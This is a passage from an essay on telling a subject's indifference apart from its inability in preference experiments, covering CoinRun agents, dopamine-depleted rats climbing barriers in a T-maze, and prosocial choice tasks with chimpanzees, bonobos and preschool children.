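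A similar problem arises in drug trials, where a new drug can look as good as an old one because neither worked in that trial. In tests of an agent's preferences, the equivalent is a maze where the agent reaches neither object. Brown and Young used 276 pairs of objects, and some include the object that the agent was trained to fetch, which can serve as the equivalent of the old drug. If the agent reliably gets that object but reaches neither object in other mazes of the same kind, it is probably not lost. It may still be unable to make out the other objects, or it may be indifferent to them.

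The FDA's text also notes that most mistakes in running a trial make real differences harder to see, so researchers who hope to find a difference have a stronger reason to be careful than those who hope to find none. Someone who expects an agent to ignore a coin likewise has less reason to be careful, because a blurred image or a short time limit will produce the result they expect. When researchers want to show that a drug does not cause some side effect, the guidance says they should ordinarily include another drug that does cause it. Researchers who claim that an agent ignores coins could reasonably meet the same standard by running an agent known to collect coins through the same levels.

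### Giving an indifferent agent a reason

To distinguish indifference from inability, the experimenter has to give the agent a reason to fetch the coin even if it doesn't care about coins. One way is to make the coin necessary for something the agent already pursues. In CoinRun, a gate could block the way to the right until the character touches the coin. The last of Chen and colleagues' ways of proving a capability is a task like this one, which the agent cannot do without the ability in question.

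Suppose an able agent, indifferent or not, gets the coin 90 per cent of the time when it needs the coin to open the gate, and an unable one touches it 10 per cent of the time. After a pass on this test alone, the probability is 0.47 for a lower ranking, 0.47 for indifference and 0.05 for inability. The test is much more useful after a failure with the lone coin. An agent that ignored the lone coin but fetches the one that opens the gate is very probably indifferent (0.82), and one that fails both tests is very probably unable (0.89). These figures assume that, under each explanation, the result of one test doesn't affect the result of the other.

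If the coin lies on the only path to the gate, the agent will run into it without having to see it. The test should place the coin in one of several side passages, so that the experimenter can count how often the agent enters the correct passage first.

The agent also has to know that touching the coin opens the gate. If it doesn't, it may fail even though it can see and reach coins. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained to collect keys for opening chests have already learned a similar rule, but the CoinRun agent has not. Teaching it the rule might create the ability that the experiment is meant to detect. Giving the same lessons to an untrained network is a partial safeguard. If the CoinRun agent learns much faster, it probably had some of the ability already. The experimenter should teach a copy of the agent rather than the original, because an agent that has learned to fetch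 coins to open gates may start fetching them when there is no gate.

If the agent fails this test too, the next step is to find out which ability is missing. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a method for navigation agents that follow written instructions. The method tests perception, memory, planning and decision separately, and traces each failed run to exactly one of them. It makes sense for an agent that is trying to follow its instructions, but it might attribute an indifferent agent's neglect to poor decisions, so it is better to rule out indifference first.

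### Choosing without knowing the alternatives

People often infer what someone likes from what that person chooses, but the inference works only if the person knew about the other options. Luo and Baillargeon (2007) found that babies take this into account (*Do 12.5-month-old infants consider what objects others can see*).

Their experiment built on a method devised by the psychologist Amanda Woodward. Infants watch a woman repeatedly reach for the same one of two toys, say a bear rather than a ball. The experimenters then swap the toys' positions and measure how long the infants look when she reaches for each. Infants tend to look longer at things they did not expect, and they look longer when she reaches for the ball, so they seem to have concluded that she prefers the bear.

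Luo and Baillargeon added screens. In one condition, the woman could see the second toy through a transparent screen, and the infants treated her reaches as evidence that she preferred the first. In another, an opaque screen hid the second toy from her but not from the infants. These infants looked about equally long whichever toy she took afterwards, as if they had not inferred a preference from her earlier reaches. In a third condition, the woman had put the second toy behind the opaque screen herself, and the infants again expected her to keep reaching for the first.

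The third condition is in effect a positive control for the infants. Those who had watched the agent place the toy formed an expectation even though they saw the same opaque screen, so confusion about the screen can't explain the equal looking. The difference must lie in what the infants thought the agent knew.

An agent that runs past a coin it cannot detect is in the same position as the woman behind the opaque screen. An observer who can see the whole level may wrongly conclude that the agent chose not to take the coin.

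Reaching for the only toy present is not evidence of a preference either. In earlier experiments described in *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information*, infants did not attribute a preference to the woman when only one toy was present. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* gives three possible explanations. The infants may have understood her goal but had no evidence of how she would rank a toy added later. They may not have seen the reach as directed at a goal, or they may not have registered which toy it was. Equal looking times fit all three explanations, so psychologists cannot tell from them which is right, just as an experimenter cannot tell why an agent left a lone coin where it was.

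In a review of this research, Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) report that infants credit the woman with a liking for a lone toy if she has to open a container or go round an obstacle to get it. They draw no such conclusion if she opens the container unnecessarily, with the toy standing next to it. They also infer a liking if the toy keeps moving and she goes to it each time. An experimenter can build both features into a single-option test by moving the coin between trials and putting it where the agent has to make a detour. An agent that takes no notice of the coin will then seldom touch it, which keeps the chance baseline low and makes each pass more informative.

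## Rat experiments that removed the alternative

A healthy rat will usually climb a barrier for four pellets of food rather than take two without climbing. A rat that has lost most of the dopamine in its nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain, usually takes the two. Dopamine is a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other, and neuroscientists have long linked it to reward, so the rat may no longer care much about food. Or it may be too weak to climb, or have forgotten where the four pellets are. The psychologist John Salamone and his colleagues tested these explanations separately, by removing first the barrier and then the two pellets.

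### Four pellets behind a barrier

Salamone and colleagues (1994), in *Anhedonia or Anergia*, used a T-shaped maze in which a rat runs up the stem and turns left or right. They put four pellets in one arm and two in the other. Some rats trained with a 44-centimetre vertical barrier in the four-pellet arm, and others trained with both arms open. The researchers then injected the nucleus accumbens with either a toxin that destroys dopamine-releasing nerve fibres or a harmless solution. The toxin cut dopamine there to between 20 and 24 per cent of the level in the control rats, according to *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices* (Morita and Kato, 2018). Testing continued for three weeks, with 30 trials a day, five days a week.

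Dopamine-depleted rats that faced the barrier switched from the four pellets to the two. Those with both arms open kept choosing the four, so they still preferred the larger portion, and could tell it from the smaller one and remember where it was. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, had a similar effect in a separate experiment, reducing choices of the larger portion only in rats that had to climb for it.

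The control without a barrier tests whether the rats recognize the object and know the route to it, but not whether they can climb. It also used different rats from the ones that gave up on the barrier, so the conclusion depends on the toxin having affected both groups alike.

### Taking away the two pellets

Cousins and colleagues (1996), in *Nucleus-Accumbens Dopamine Depletions Alter Relative Response Allocation*, tested whether depleted rats could climb by leaving the other arm empty. The only food was then behind the barrier, which makes this a single-option test. The depleted rats still chose that arm, climbed the barrier and ate the pellets. A rat is unlikely to get past a tall barrier by accident, so the chance baseline should be close to zero, and the result is strong evidence that the rats could climb and wanted the pellets enough to do so.

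Morita and Kato note, however, that depletion slightly weakened the preference for the barrier arm for a time, even though the other arm was empty. Some rats may briefly have been less able to climb, less willing to climb or less sure where the food was. Depleted rats also took longer to open the door at the start of the maze in all three versions of the task, including the one without a barrier, but this slowness wore off.

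Slowness alone cannot explain why rats switched to the two pellets, because rats without a barrier were also slow and still chose the four. The switch also outlasted the slowness, so the later weeks give the most informative comparison. By then, depleted rats readily climbed the barrier when the other arm was empty but still avoided it when the other arm held two pellets. In the first week, weakness may have caused some of the avoidance. An experimenter who ran the control only in the third week would have missed that possibility.

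### What a loss of appetite looks like

Salamone's group also compared depleted rats with rats that really did have less appetite, using a different task that Cousins and Salamone (1994) describe in *Nucleus-Accumbens Dopamine Depletions in Rats Affect Relative Response Allocation*. A rat can press a lever five times for a pellet or walk over and eat ordinary laboratory chow, which it likes less. Untreated rats get most of their food by pressing.

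*Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* (Salamone, Correa and colleagues, 2018) reviews the results. Rats with depleted or blocked dopamine press less and eat much more chow. Rats that have just had a meal also press less, but they eat less chow too. Several kinds of appetite suppressant reduce pressing without increasing how much chow rats eat. When both foods are free, low doses of dopamine-blocking drugs change neither the total amount rats eat nor which food they prefer.

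The well-fed rats show that the test can detect a loss of appetite, just as the standard drug in a clinical trial shows that the trial can detect a drug's effect. Mai, Sommer and Hauber (2011) varied hunger, the variable that Bitterman worried about in his goldfish, in the T-maze itself. They found that depleted rats were less willing than control rats to choose the effortful option, whether the rats were hungry or full.

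People can accept these results and still disagree about whether a rat that will not climb "wants" the four pellets. Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues (2018), in *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy*, separate seeking a reward from consuming it, and dopamine loss mainly affects seeking. They quote a patient with apathy, a loss of motivation that often accompanies brain disease. She had stopped reading and sewing because she couldn't be bothered, but she greatly enjoyed the cinema when her daughter took her. Asked whether she would like to sew again, she said that part of her wanted to say yes. If wanting something includes being willing to work for it, she wanted to sew less than she once had. If it means enjoying the thing when it comes without effort, we can't tell from the interview whether she still wanted to sew.

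### The same barrier in both arms

Experimenters can also put an identical barrier in the arm with two pellets. The rat then has to climb to get any food, and the arms differ only in portion size. To choose the four pellets reliably, it must be able to climb, tell the portions apart and remember which side is which. Salamone and colleagues describe a study in which mice on haloperidol avoided the barrier when only the arm with the larger portion had one. When both arms had a barrier, the drug did not affect their choices.

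Researchers in Oxford used this control to study damage to the medial frontal cortex. In *The role of rat medial frontal cortex in effort-based decision making* (2002), rats climbed a barrier for the larger portion on almost every trial before surgery, but almost always took the smaller one afterwards. They went back to choosing the larger portion when both arms had identical barriers. They also chose it when the researchers lowered the single barrier or increased the difference in food, so they had not become completely insensitive to effort or reward.

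Croxson, Walton and colleagues (2014) report in *Unilateral medial frontal cortex lesions cause a cognitive decision-making deficit in rats* that when they later removed the barrier in front of the smaller portion, the rats returned to the easy arm. If the rats had simply recovered their strength or memory by the time of the control, they should have kept climbing.

Croxson and colleagues ran the control on rats with damage on one side of the brain. In their first experiment, every group climbed for the larger portion on more than 75 per cent of trials before surgery. Four groups of five or six rats then had surgery that damaged the medial frontal cortex and part of the dopamine system. When testing resumed, these groups at first climbed on fewer than 20 per cent of trials, while seven rats that had surgery without the damage averaged 72 per cent. In the control, which had barriers in both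 arms, every group chose the larger portion on more than 68 per cent of trials by the third day.

A second experiment tested the two kinds of damage separately. Damage to the dopamine system on one side had no lasting effect on choices, but nine rats with frontal damage alone climbed the barrier on only 30 per cent of trials. When both arms had barriers, these nine chose the larger portion significantly less often than the other groups on the first two days. They remained somewhat behind on the third, so the researchers added two more days of testing. By the fifth day the rats were choosing the larger portion on more than 85 per cent of trials.

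The barriers in this control were 20 centimetres high, whereas the rats had first refused a 30-centimetre barrier. A rat that can climb the lower barrier may be unable to climb the higher one. Croxson and colleagues reply that earlier rats with damage on both sides of the brain passed with two 30-centimetre barriers. Their reply is reasonable, but using the higher barriers again would have been simpler.

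Holec, Pirot and Euston (2014), in *Not all effort is equal*, damaged the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the same frontal region, in nine rats. At the end of training, these rats had climbed for the larger portion on 86 per cent of trials. On the first day of testing after surgery, they did so on 24 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for eight comparison rats. When each arm had a high ramp, both groups chose the larger portion more often than before, but the damaged rats still chose it significantly less often than the comparison rats.

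Holec and colleagues think the damaged rats had formed a habit of turning towards the easy arm. A habit would also explain why Croxson's rats took several days to change. But Holec's rats had up to 60 trials in their single session with equal ramps, about as many as Croxson's rats had in five days, so lack of practice is not an obvious explanation. The damage may have affected something besides how the rats weighed effort against food.

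In video of the first ten trials on the first day after surgery, the damaged rats turned into the arm with the larger portion 71 per cent of the time but climbed the ramp only 7 per cent of the time. The comparison rats did so 89 and 83 per cent of the time, respectively. Damaged rats often put their paws on the ramp, backed away and went to the other arm. They seem to have known where the larger portion was and to have set off for it. Later in the session, they turned towards the easy arm from the start. The difference between 71 and 89 per cent was not quite significant (p = 0.052), but with so few rats this is only weak evidence that the groups began with the same preference.

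In another of Holec and colleagues' tasks, rats had to push down a lever weighted with 40 per cent of their body weight to get the larger reward. Two of the six damaged rats ended up almost never pressing the heavy lever. On video, these two usually went to it during the first 10 to 20 trials but could not push it all the way down, and they switched to the easy lever after many failures. Avoidance that starts with inability can look like a preference if an experimenter records only the later choices, so the first attempts are worth recording separately.

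Climbing can also be painful. *Effects of chemotherapy on cognitive and physical effort-based decision-making tasks in rats* uses the T-maze with rats given chemotherapy, which can damage the nerves in their paws. The easy arm contains a flat surface with the same texture as the barrier, so a rat that dislikes the feel of the barrier has a similar reason to avoid the easy arm.

### Effort or fading values

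In the dopamine experiments, the controls make it unlikely that the rats switched because they couldn't climb or had generally lost interest in food. Salamone and colleagues conclude that dopamine loss changes the trade-off between effort and reward. Suppose that a rat normally values a reward at one pellet less if it has to climb for it. Four pellets behind a barrier are then worth three, which is more than two free ones. If depletion increases that reduction to three pellets, the four are worth only one, which is less than two but still better than nothing.

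Morita and Kato reproduce the switch with a simulated rat that has no cost for effort. They model the maze as a chain of places. At each place the rat can stay or go on, and it tends to choose the action with the higher learned value, Q. After each action, the model makes three calculations:

δ = R + max Q(next actions) − Q(last action)

Q(last action) ← Q(last action) + αδ

every Q ← (1 − φ)Q

Here R is the food the rat has just received, and δ is the prediction error, or how much better things have turned out than expected. Many neuroscientists think dopamine carries this signal. The learning rate α is 0.5. The decay rate φ is 0.01, so every value fades by one per cent at each time step. Morita and Kato model dopamine depletion by shrinking each increase in value to a quarter of its normal size. The values then fade faster than food can restore them.

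In this model, the barrier is one more place between the junction and the four pellets. The rat learns the value of crossing the barrier from the food, then learns the value of turning towards the barrier from the value of crossing it. Depletion weakens both updates, but it weakens the value of turning towards the two pellets only once, because that turn leads directly to food.

As a simplification, suppose that each update passes on a fraction f of the value. Turning towards the four pellets behind the barrier is worth 4f², and turning towards the two free pellets is worth 2f, so the rat prefers the barrier arm only if f exceeds one half. If depletion reduces f from 0.8 to 0.4, the value of the barrier arm falls from 2.56 to 0.64 and that of the free arm from 1.6 to 0.8. The table compares these values after depletion with those from the effort account, listing the four-pellet arm first.

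| Test | Climbing costs three pellets | Values fade, f = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier in the four-pellet arm only | 1 against 2 | 0.64 against 0.8 |
| No barrier | 4 against 2 | 1.6 against 0.8 |
| Barrier, with the other arm empty | 1 against 0 | 0.64 against 0 |
| Barriers in both arms | 1 against −1 | 0.64 against 0.32 |

Both accounts predict that the rat will take the smaller portion in the first test and choose the arm with four pellets in the other three, so the controls cannot distinguish between the accounts.

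An earlier version of the full simulation did not fit all the data. It predicted that, with the other arm empty, depleted rats would lose much of their preference for the barrier arm and not regain it, and that they would remain slow. Morita and Kato corrected this by assuming that the signal for food received gradually doubles in strength after depletion. The simulated rats then recovered as the real ones had, although their speed improved less. Some experiments have found that a brainstem area that may carry this signal becomes more active after dopamine loss, but others found no change or a decrease. Because Morita and Kato added the assumption to remove a mismatch, the improved fit only modestly supports their account.

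Replacing the barrier with a flat detour that takes as long to cross could help to distinguish the two explanations. If the problem is the effort of climbing, depleted rats should go back to choosing the four pellets. If the problem is the extra step between the turn and the food, they should still choose the two pellets.

Salamone and colleagues describe an experiment by Floresco and colleagues that comes close to this test. Rats could press one lever once for two pellets or another lever up to 20 times for four. A dopamine-blocking drug made them less likely to choose the lever that needed more presses. The delay before the food did not explain the change, which counts against an account based on waiting alone. But 20 presses are also a longer chain of actions than one, so fading values could still contribute.

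The two accounts may also overlap. *Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks* (Verguts, Vassena and Silvetti, 2015) models exerting effort as an action whose value depends on the rewards and costs that have followed it before. An animal with a fault in learning this value could seem unwilling to work, and it would be hard to tell whether the effort or the learning was the cause.

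### A visible platform and an uncovered pellet

In two other common tests, researchers suspect that an animal has lost an ability, so they need a control to confirm that it still has the motive. In the Morris water maze, a rat swims in cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. It has to learn the platform's position from landmarks around the room. Rats are keen to get out of the water, so the experimenter does not need to make them hungry.

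In 1982, Richard Morris and colleagues reported that rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, were much worse than other rats at finding the hidden platform. Poor swimming, poor eyesight or a weaker urge to escape could have produced the same result, so the researchers also tested the rats with a platform that stood above the water. The rats with hippocampal damage could swim to it. Because this required them to see the platform, swim and want to escape, their problem with the hidden platform was probably that they didn't know the route. The test is less conclusive about eyesight, because a rat with blurred vision might see a nearby platform but not the landmarks on the far wall.

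The buried-food test measures an animal's sense of smell. The experimenter hides a piece of food under the bedding of a cage and times how long a hungry mouse takes to find it. A slow mouse may be unable to smell the food, but it may also have little appetite or move very little. In the control, the food lies on top of the bedding. If a slow mouse goes straight to this food and eats it, it can recognise food, wants it and can walk to it, so the remaining explanation is that it has trouble detecting food it cannot see.

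The surface pellet does not test digging, though. A mouse with a normal sense of smell that cannot or will not dig would pass the control and fail the test. The experimenter can look for this by watching where the mouse sniffs and digs. A mouse that digs all over the cage probably cannot smell the food, while one that keeps sniffing at the right spot without digging probably can.

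## Animal studies in which a missing control changed the conclusion

Some animal experiments test whether an animal wants to feed another. A chimpanzee can choose to get food only for itself, or to get the same food and also feed its neighbour. If it chooses the second option no more often than when the neighbouring cage is empty, it seems not to care whether the neighbour eats. But it may not know that its choice feeds the neighbour, or it may not be paying attention to the neighbour's food. In the best-known of these experiments, the researchers never ran the test that would have distinguished these explanations.

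### Feeding a neighbour at no cost

In the prosocial choice task, an animal chooses between an option that feeds both itself and a partner (written 1/1) and one that feeds only itself (1/0). The animal might pick 1/1 simply because it likes the sight of more food, so psychologists compare how often it picks 1/1 when a partner is next door and when nobody is there.

Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005), in *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, gave the task to 18 adult chimpanzees at two sites. The seven chimpanzees in Louisiana had lived together for at least 15 years. Each faced a partner across a device with two extending arms, and pulling a handle pushed one tray towards the chooser and another towards the partner. The 11 chimpanzees in Texas had no experience of such experiments. They sat next to their partners and pulled a hose to bring food within reach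 from one of two stacked trays.

The Louisiana chimpanzees chose 1/1 on 58 per cent of trials with a partner and 56 per cent alone. The Texas chimpanzees chose it on 48 per cent of trials with or without a partner, and no individual at either site chose it significantly more often with a partner. The position of the food had more influence than the presence of a partner. In Louisiana, the odds of choosing 1/1 were 95 per cent higher when it was on the right, but only 11 per cent higher when a partner was present, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

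Silk and colleagues did run preliminary tests, which showed that the chimpanzees could work the device and expected food only from their own side. In Texas, the researchers also mixed in trials with food for the chooser on one tray and food for the partner on the other. When the chimpanzees made a choice, they took their own food more than 90 per cent of the time, but they made no choice on over 40 per cent of these trials.

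An animal that looked only at its own side of the device could pass all these checks, so they don't show that the chimpanzees knew that pulling a handle also fed the partner. Silk and colleagues think it unlikely that the chimpanzees missed this. Chimpanzees are good at working such devices, the choosers had many chances to watch their partners eat, and in Louisiana each animal took both roles. Partners also begged at times, as if they knew who controlled the food. These arguments are reasonable, but begging is evidence of what the partner understood, not the chooser, and a chooser could watch its partner eat without realizing that its own pull had delivered the food.

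The researchers also calculated that if the Louisiana chimpanzees had been 15 per cent more likely to choose 1/1 with a partner, there was only a 3.5 per cent chance that none of them would have shown a detectable difference, so there were enough trials. But the calculation depends on the assumption that a chimpanzee that cared about its partner would choose differently in this task. Like a drug trial that doesn't include a drug already known to work, the experiment had no condition in which anyone would confidently expect an effect, such as a mother choosing for her own offspring.

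In *What's in it for me?*, Jensen, Hare and colleagues (2006) had chimpanzees pull a rope that brought them food and moved a second piece to either a partner's room or an empty one. In other trials, the chooser got nothing and could only affect whether the partner got food. Before each experiment, the chimpanzees had to show that they knew how to work the device to get the most food for themselves. In the first experiment, they strongly preferred the option that fed the partner, but they showed the same preference in control trials. Jensen and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees consider only their own gain, and so act out of neither altruism nor spite.

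Both groups also discussed human evolution. Silk and colleagues suggest that concern for others may have developed only in humans. According to *In spite of ourselves*, a Max Planck Society article about the rope experiments, if chimpanzees have neither altruism nor spite, both probably arose in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. These are broad claims to base on animals choosing between two trays about equally often.

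### Letting the subject collect both portions

An experimenter can test whether an animal knows where the second piece of food goes by keeping the options the same but letting the animal reach the partner's side and eat the food there. This is called a knowledge probe. Choosing 1/1 now gives the animal two pieces, so even a completely selfish animal has a reason to prefer it, just as an agent indifferent to coins has a reason to fetch one that opens a gate.

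Tan, Kwetuenda and Hare (2015), in *Preference or paradigm?*, counted 22 previous experiments that used the prosocial choice task with monkeys and apes. Only nine included a knowledge probe, and neither of Silk's did. Researchers commonly let the animal try each option a fixed number of times instead, between two and 30. Tan and colleagues objected that nobody had shown how many trials are enough, and that an animal that can't enter the partner's room learns only what it gets for itself.

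One study tested bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Two people each held out a tray with two slices of fruit, and the bonobo got one slice from the tray it chose. The second slice went into the next room if the bonobo chose one tray, and into a bucket if it chose the other. In the knowledge probe, the door between the rooms was open, and a bonobo passed by choosing the tray next to the other room in eight out of ten consecutive trials. Some bonobos passed in eight trials and others took 25, so a fixed number of practice trials would have been too few for some animals.

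Of the 20 bonobos that started, three were uncomfortable on their own and seven had not passed the preliminary tests by the end of the field trip. Without those tests, the seven could have chosen at random in the experiment, and their choices could have counted as evidence of indifference.

The ten that passed chose the tray that fed a partner on 79 per cent of trials, but they chose the same tray on 84 per cent of trials when the next room was empty and they could not enter it. They had learned to go to that side during the probe, and they had no reason to stop because both trays now gave them one slice. The probe showed what they knew, but it also gave them a habit that could hide their preference. Jensen's chimpanzees may have picked up their bias in the same way.

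Tan and colleagues then ran a test in which the bonobos' habit favoured the selfish tray. One tray gave the bonobo two slices and its partner none (2/0), while the other gave it one slice and its partner three (1/3). A bonobo had to choose 2/0 to pass the preliminary test, so it could feed its partner only by breaking the habit and giving up a slice. Seven bonobos chose the generous tray on 39 per cent of trials on average, which did not differ significantly from chance. Two of them took the selfish tray nine times out of ten, and one took the generous tray as often.

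That one bonobo may have been generous, or it may have liked being near its partner, who was on the same side as the generous tray. The preliminary test was also weaker this time, because the bonobos could not enter the other room. A bonobo could have passed by learning which tray gave it more fruit, without knowing what happened to the rest.

A better solution is to keep the probe and swap the positions of the options from trial to trial, so that choosing one side doesn't become a habit. Tan and colleagues found that the experiments combining a probe with such swapping had not produced a bias. Swapping is easy with stacked trays, since the experimenter only has to move the food.

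### Children who failed the chimpanzees' test

An animal that passes a knowledge probe might still not notice its partner's food during the test. The animal has a good reason to look at the far dish during the probe, when the dish holds a second helping for it, but not during the test, when the food is for its partner.

Burkart and Rueth (2013), in *Preschool Children Fail Primate Prosocial Game Because of Attentional Task Demands*, looked for this problem in children, who already help and share in many ways by the age of two. They put 31 pairs from day-care centres in Zurich into two adjoining playpens, with a device of two stacked trays in front of them. One child in each pair, aged between two and five, was the chooser, and first had to pass a knowledge probe with the partition between the playpens removed.

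The children then played two games. One was the usual choice between 1/1 and 1/0. In the other, the choosing child had no way to get a snack, and the only one, sweet or salty, was on the partner's side. The child could pull the tray that delivered it, pull an empty tray or do nothing. Burkart and Rueth call this the costly version because pulling takes a little effort. It resembles a single-option test because it removes the reward that competes for the child's attention.

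In the costly version, the children pulled the tray with the snack 30 percentage points more often when a partner was there. In the usual version, the difference was only 7 points and was not significant. Someone who had run only the usual version could have concluded that Swiss preschoolers were indifferent to the partner.

Burkart and Rueth had also predicted how the children would behave if attention was the problem, and all three predictions held. When the children could get a snack for themselves, they looked at the partner's dish less often before pulling, and they pulled faster, about as fast as in trials where only they could get anything. After feeding the partner, they took no notice of the partner collecting the food in 43.5 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent in the costly version.

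Children who don't look at someone's dish could simply not care about that person. These children did care, as they showed in the version where sharing meant giving something up, but this evidence alone can't rule out indifference in chimpanzees. A chimpanzee that ignores its partner's tray may be distracted by its own food or uninterested in the tray, and measuring where it looks won't distinguish the two. The experimenter has to take away the chimpanzee's own food and see what it does.

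### One handle or two

In *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, House, Silk and colleagues (2014) fixed two food bins more than an arm's length apart on an enclosure in Texas. A chimpanzee could bring both bins within reach by holding a handle, but from there it could take food only from the nearer one. The researchers did not isolate the animals, so any member of the group could come and go.

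When the only food was in the far bin, where another chimpanzee could take it, the animals at the handle pulled on 15 per cent of trials. They pulled on 5 per cent of trials when there was no food, and on 7 per cent when a piece of food lay on the ground where nobody could reach it. As the trials went on, they pulled less when nobody could benefit, but continued at the same low rate when another chimpanzee could.

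This is weak evidence that the partner's food made some difference, since the percentages come to about 11 pulls in 72 trials against four in 78. The chimpanzee at the handle might also have hoped for a share, although the others usually got the food first.

House and colleagues then ran a knowledge probe, changing the device so that the chimpanzee at the handle could reach the far bin itself. Only four animals were willing to be tested alone. Their odds of pulling when the only food was in that bin were about 45 times as high as in the ordinary trials, and most of them pulled readily from the start. These four knew how to get food out of the far bin but rarely did so when it was for another chimpanzee. The probe makes the conclusion about the chimpanzees less favorable, because it rules out the explanation that they did not understand the device.

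In a second study, House and colleagues put two of these devices side by side, so that the chimpanzees could choose between handles. In 57 per cent of the trials in which they made a choice, they chose 1/1 over 1/0. That fell to 50 per cent when the researchers put an unreachable piece of food beside the 1/0 device, which suggests that the slight preference was for the side with more food. When one handle fed both animals and the other fed only the partner, the chimpanzees chose the first 99 per cent of the time.

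If their own food had been distracting the chimpanzees, they should have become more generous when they could get none, but they did not. Choosing between a handle that fed only the partner and one that fed nobody, they picked the generous one 54 per cent of the time, and they pulled neither in 38 per cent of all such trials. So Burkart and Rueth's explanation does not seem to fit these chimpanzees. House and colleagues suspect that comparing two devices hinders them, because it is either harder or less interesting.

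However, the chimpanzees in the second study came from different groups and had never seen the device before. The researchers inferred from the behaviour of the animals in the first study that these chimpanzees understood the far bins. The 99 per cent result shows that they could get food for themselves, and Silk and colleagues' attention trials showed the same in 2005. A knowledge probe on the same animals would have made the second study much easier to interpret.

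### Tokens in place of trays

Victoria Horner and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous prosocial choice by chimpanzees*, used tokens instead of trays. Each chimpanzee chose from a bucket containing many tokens of two kinds. If it handed the experimenter one kind, both it and its partner got food. If it handed over the other kind, only it got food. The food was wrapped in opaque material, so the chimpanzee could not see it while choosing. Chimpanzees chose the token that brought food for both more often with a partner than in the control condition.

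The token task does not require the animal to keep track of four dishes, but it also hides the food. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the chimpanzees did better because they had less to track or because they could not see anything tempting.

Horner and colleagues left out the knowledge probe because it might create a bias. As a further precaution, they made the generous token the one that each chimpanzee had liked less beforehand. Tan and colleagues reply that a positive result is also hard to interpret without a probe, since an animal might choose the generous token to try to get the extra food for itself. This seems a fair objection to the claim that the chimpanzees were being kind. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they could tell the options apart, because an animal that did not connect the tokens with the partner's room would have had no reason to change its choices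 when a partner arrived.

*Recent developments in parrot cognition* (2022) describes a probe with tokens in which a parrot without a partner could walk into the next compartment and eat both rewards.

Chimpanzees may also be more generous to relatives. In *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees* (2018), six chimpanzees, each paired with its mother or offspring in the same compartment, chose on a screen between feeding both, only themselves or only the other. They fed both on 79 per cent of choices. When they could feed only one of the two, they preferred to feed themselves. This does not contradict Silk and colleagues, whose title mentions only unrelated animals, but it suggests that the missing comparison with relatives would have been worth running.

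### Results that survived better controls

Some failures have persisted under better controls. In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality in both prosocial choice task and group service paradigm*, Verspeek and colleagues (2022) tested a group of 13 bonobos at a Belgian zoo with a design that addressed most of the earlier criticisms. They used stacked trays, swapped the positions of the options and let the bonobos choose when to take part and with whom. They counted choices only from the seven bonobos that had passed a knowledge probe.

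These seven bonobos chose the 1/1 option, which provided a second grape, on 53 per cent of trials when another bonobo could take that grape and on 49 per cent when a transparent panel blocked access to it. As with Silk's chimpanzees, the position of the food affected their choices far more than the partner did. Five of the seven had a favourite handle, which may have made any preference for feeding others harder to detect.

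The table lists the experiments that offered a choice between 1/1 and 1/0 and compared trials with and without a partner who could eat. The last column gives the change in the percentage of 1/1 choices when a partner could eat.

| Experiment | Passed a knowledge probe | Options changed places | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silk and colleagues, Louisiana chimpanzees | No probe | Yes | +2 |
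| Silk and colleagues, Texas chimpanzees | No probe | Yes | 0 |
| Tan and colleagues, bonobos | Yes | No | −5 |
| Burkart and Rueth, children | Yes | Yes | +7 |
| Verspeek and colleagues, bonobos | Yes | Yes | +4 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Counting only subjects that pass the probe therefore makes ignorance a poor explanation for the bonobos' choices. But the children's result shows that a subject can pass the probe, care about its partner and still fail the test. Selecting the animals that pass may also skew the sample, since those that learn fastest to get the most food may be the most focused on getting it.

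Verspeek and colleagues therefore added a second test with one handle and one grape. A bonobo could either hold the handle so that another could take the grape, or leave the handle alone. Ten bonobos had first shown that they could pull the handle, hold it and get a grape for themselves. In the test, a bonobo pulled the handle in 29 per cent of the trials with a grape and about 1 per cent of those without, but usually let go before another could take the grape. Other bonobos got the grape in only eight of 350 trials, all with a bonobo under eight years old at the handle and none with an adult.

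This is much stronger evidence of indifference than the 2005 experiment, because the bonobos had shown they could do what was needed and had no food of their own to distract them. It still isn't conclusive. Two females monopolised the grapes in the trials where the puller could eat, and such competition may have kept others away from the handle. Verspeek and colleagues also suggest that adults may let go once they realise someone else will benefit, which would make them unwilling rather than indifferent.

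Positive results also need controls. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007), chimpanzees used a newly learned skill to help an unrelated chimpanzee reach food. But an animal may work a device because it enjoys doing so, and help its partner only by accident. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (2024) describes capuchin monkeys that passed tokens into the next compartment whether or not another monkey was there to receive them.

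In *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) tested whether chimpanzees were helping a partner or just playing with the equipment. For one group, an action released food to a partner. For another group, the same action prevented the partner from getting food. The chimpanzees performed the action regardless of its effect on the partner. Without the second group, the researchers might have reported that chimpanzees are helpful.

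That does not explain every case of helping. The 2024 review also describes chimpanzees that could remove a peg to send food or another object to a partner. They did so more often when a partner was actively asking for it than when the partner did not ask or nobody was there. Chimpanzees may respond to requests and still take little interest in a neighbour who sits quietly beside an empty dish. "Indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members" is too broad a description of such an animal, although it may accurately describe how the animal behaves when faced with two trays.

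### A flat string and a small mirror

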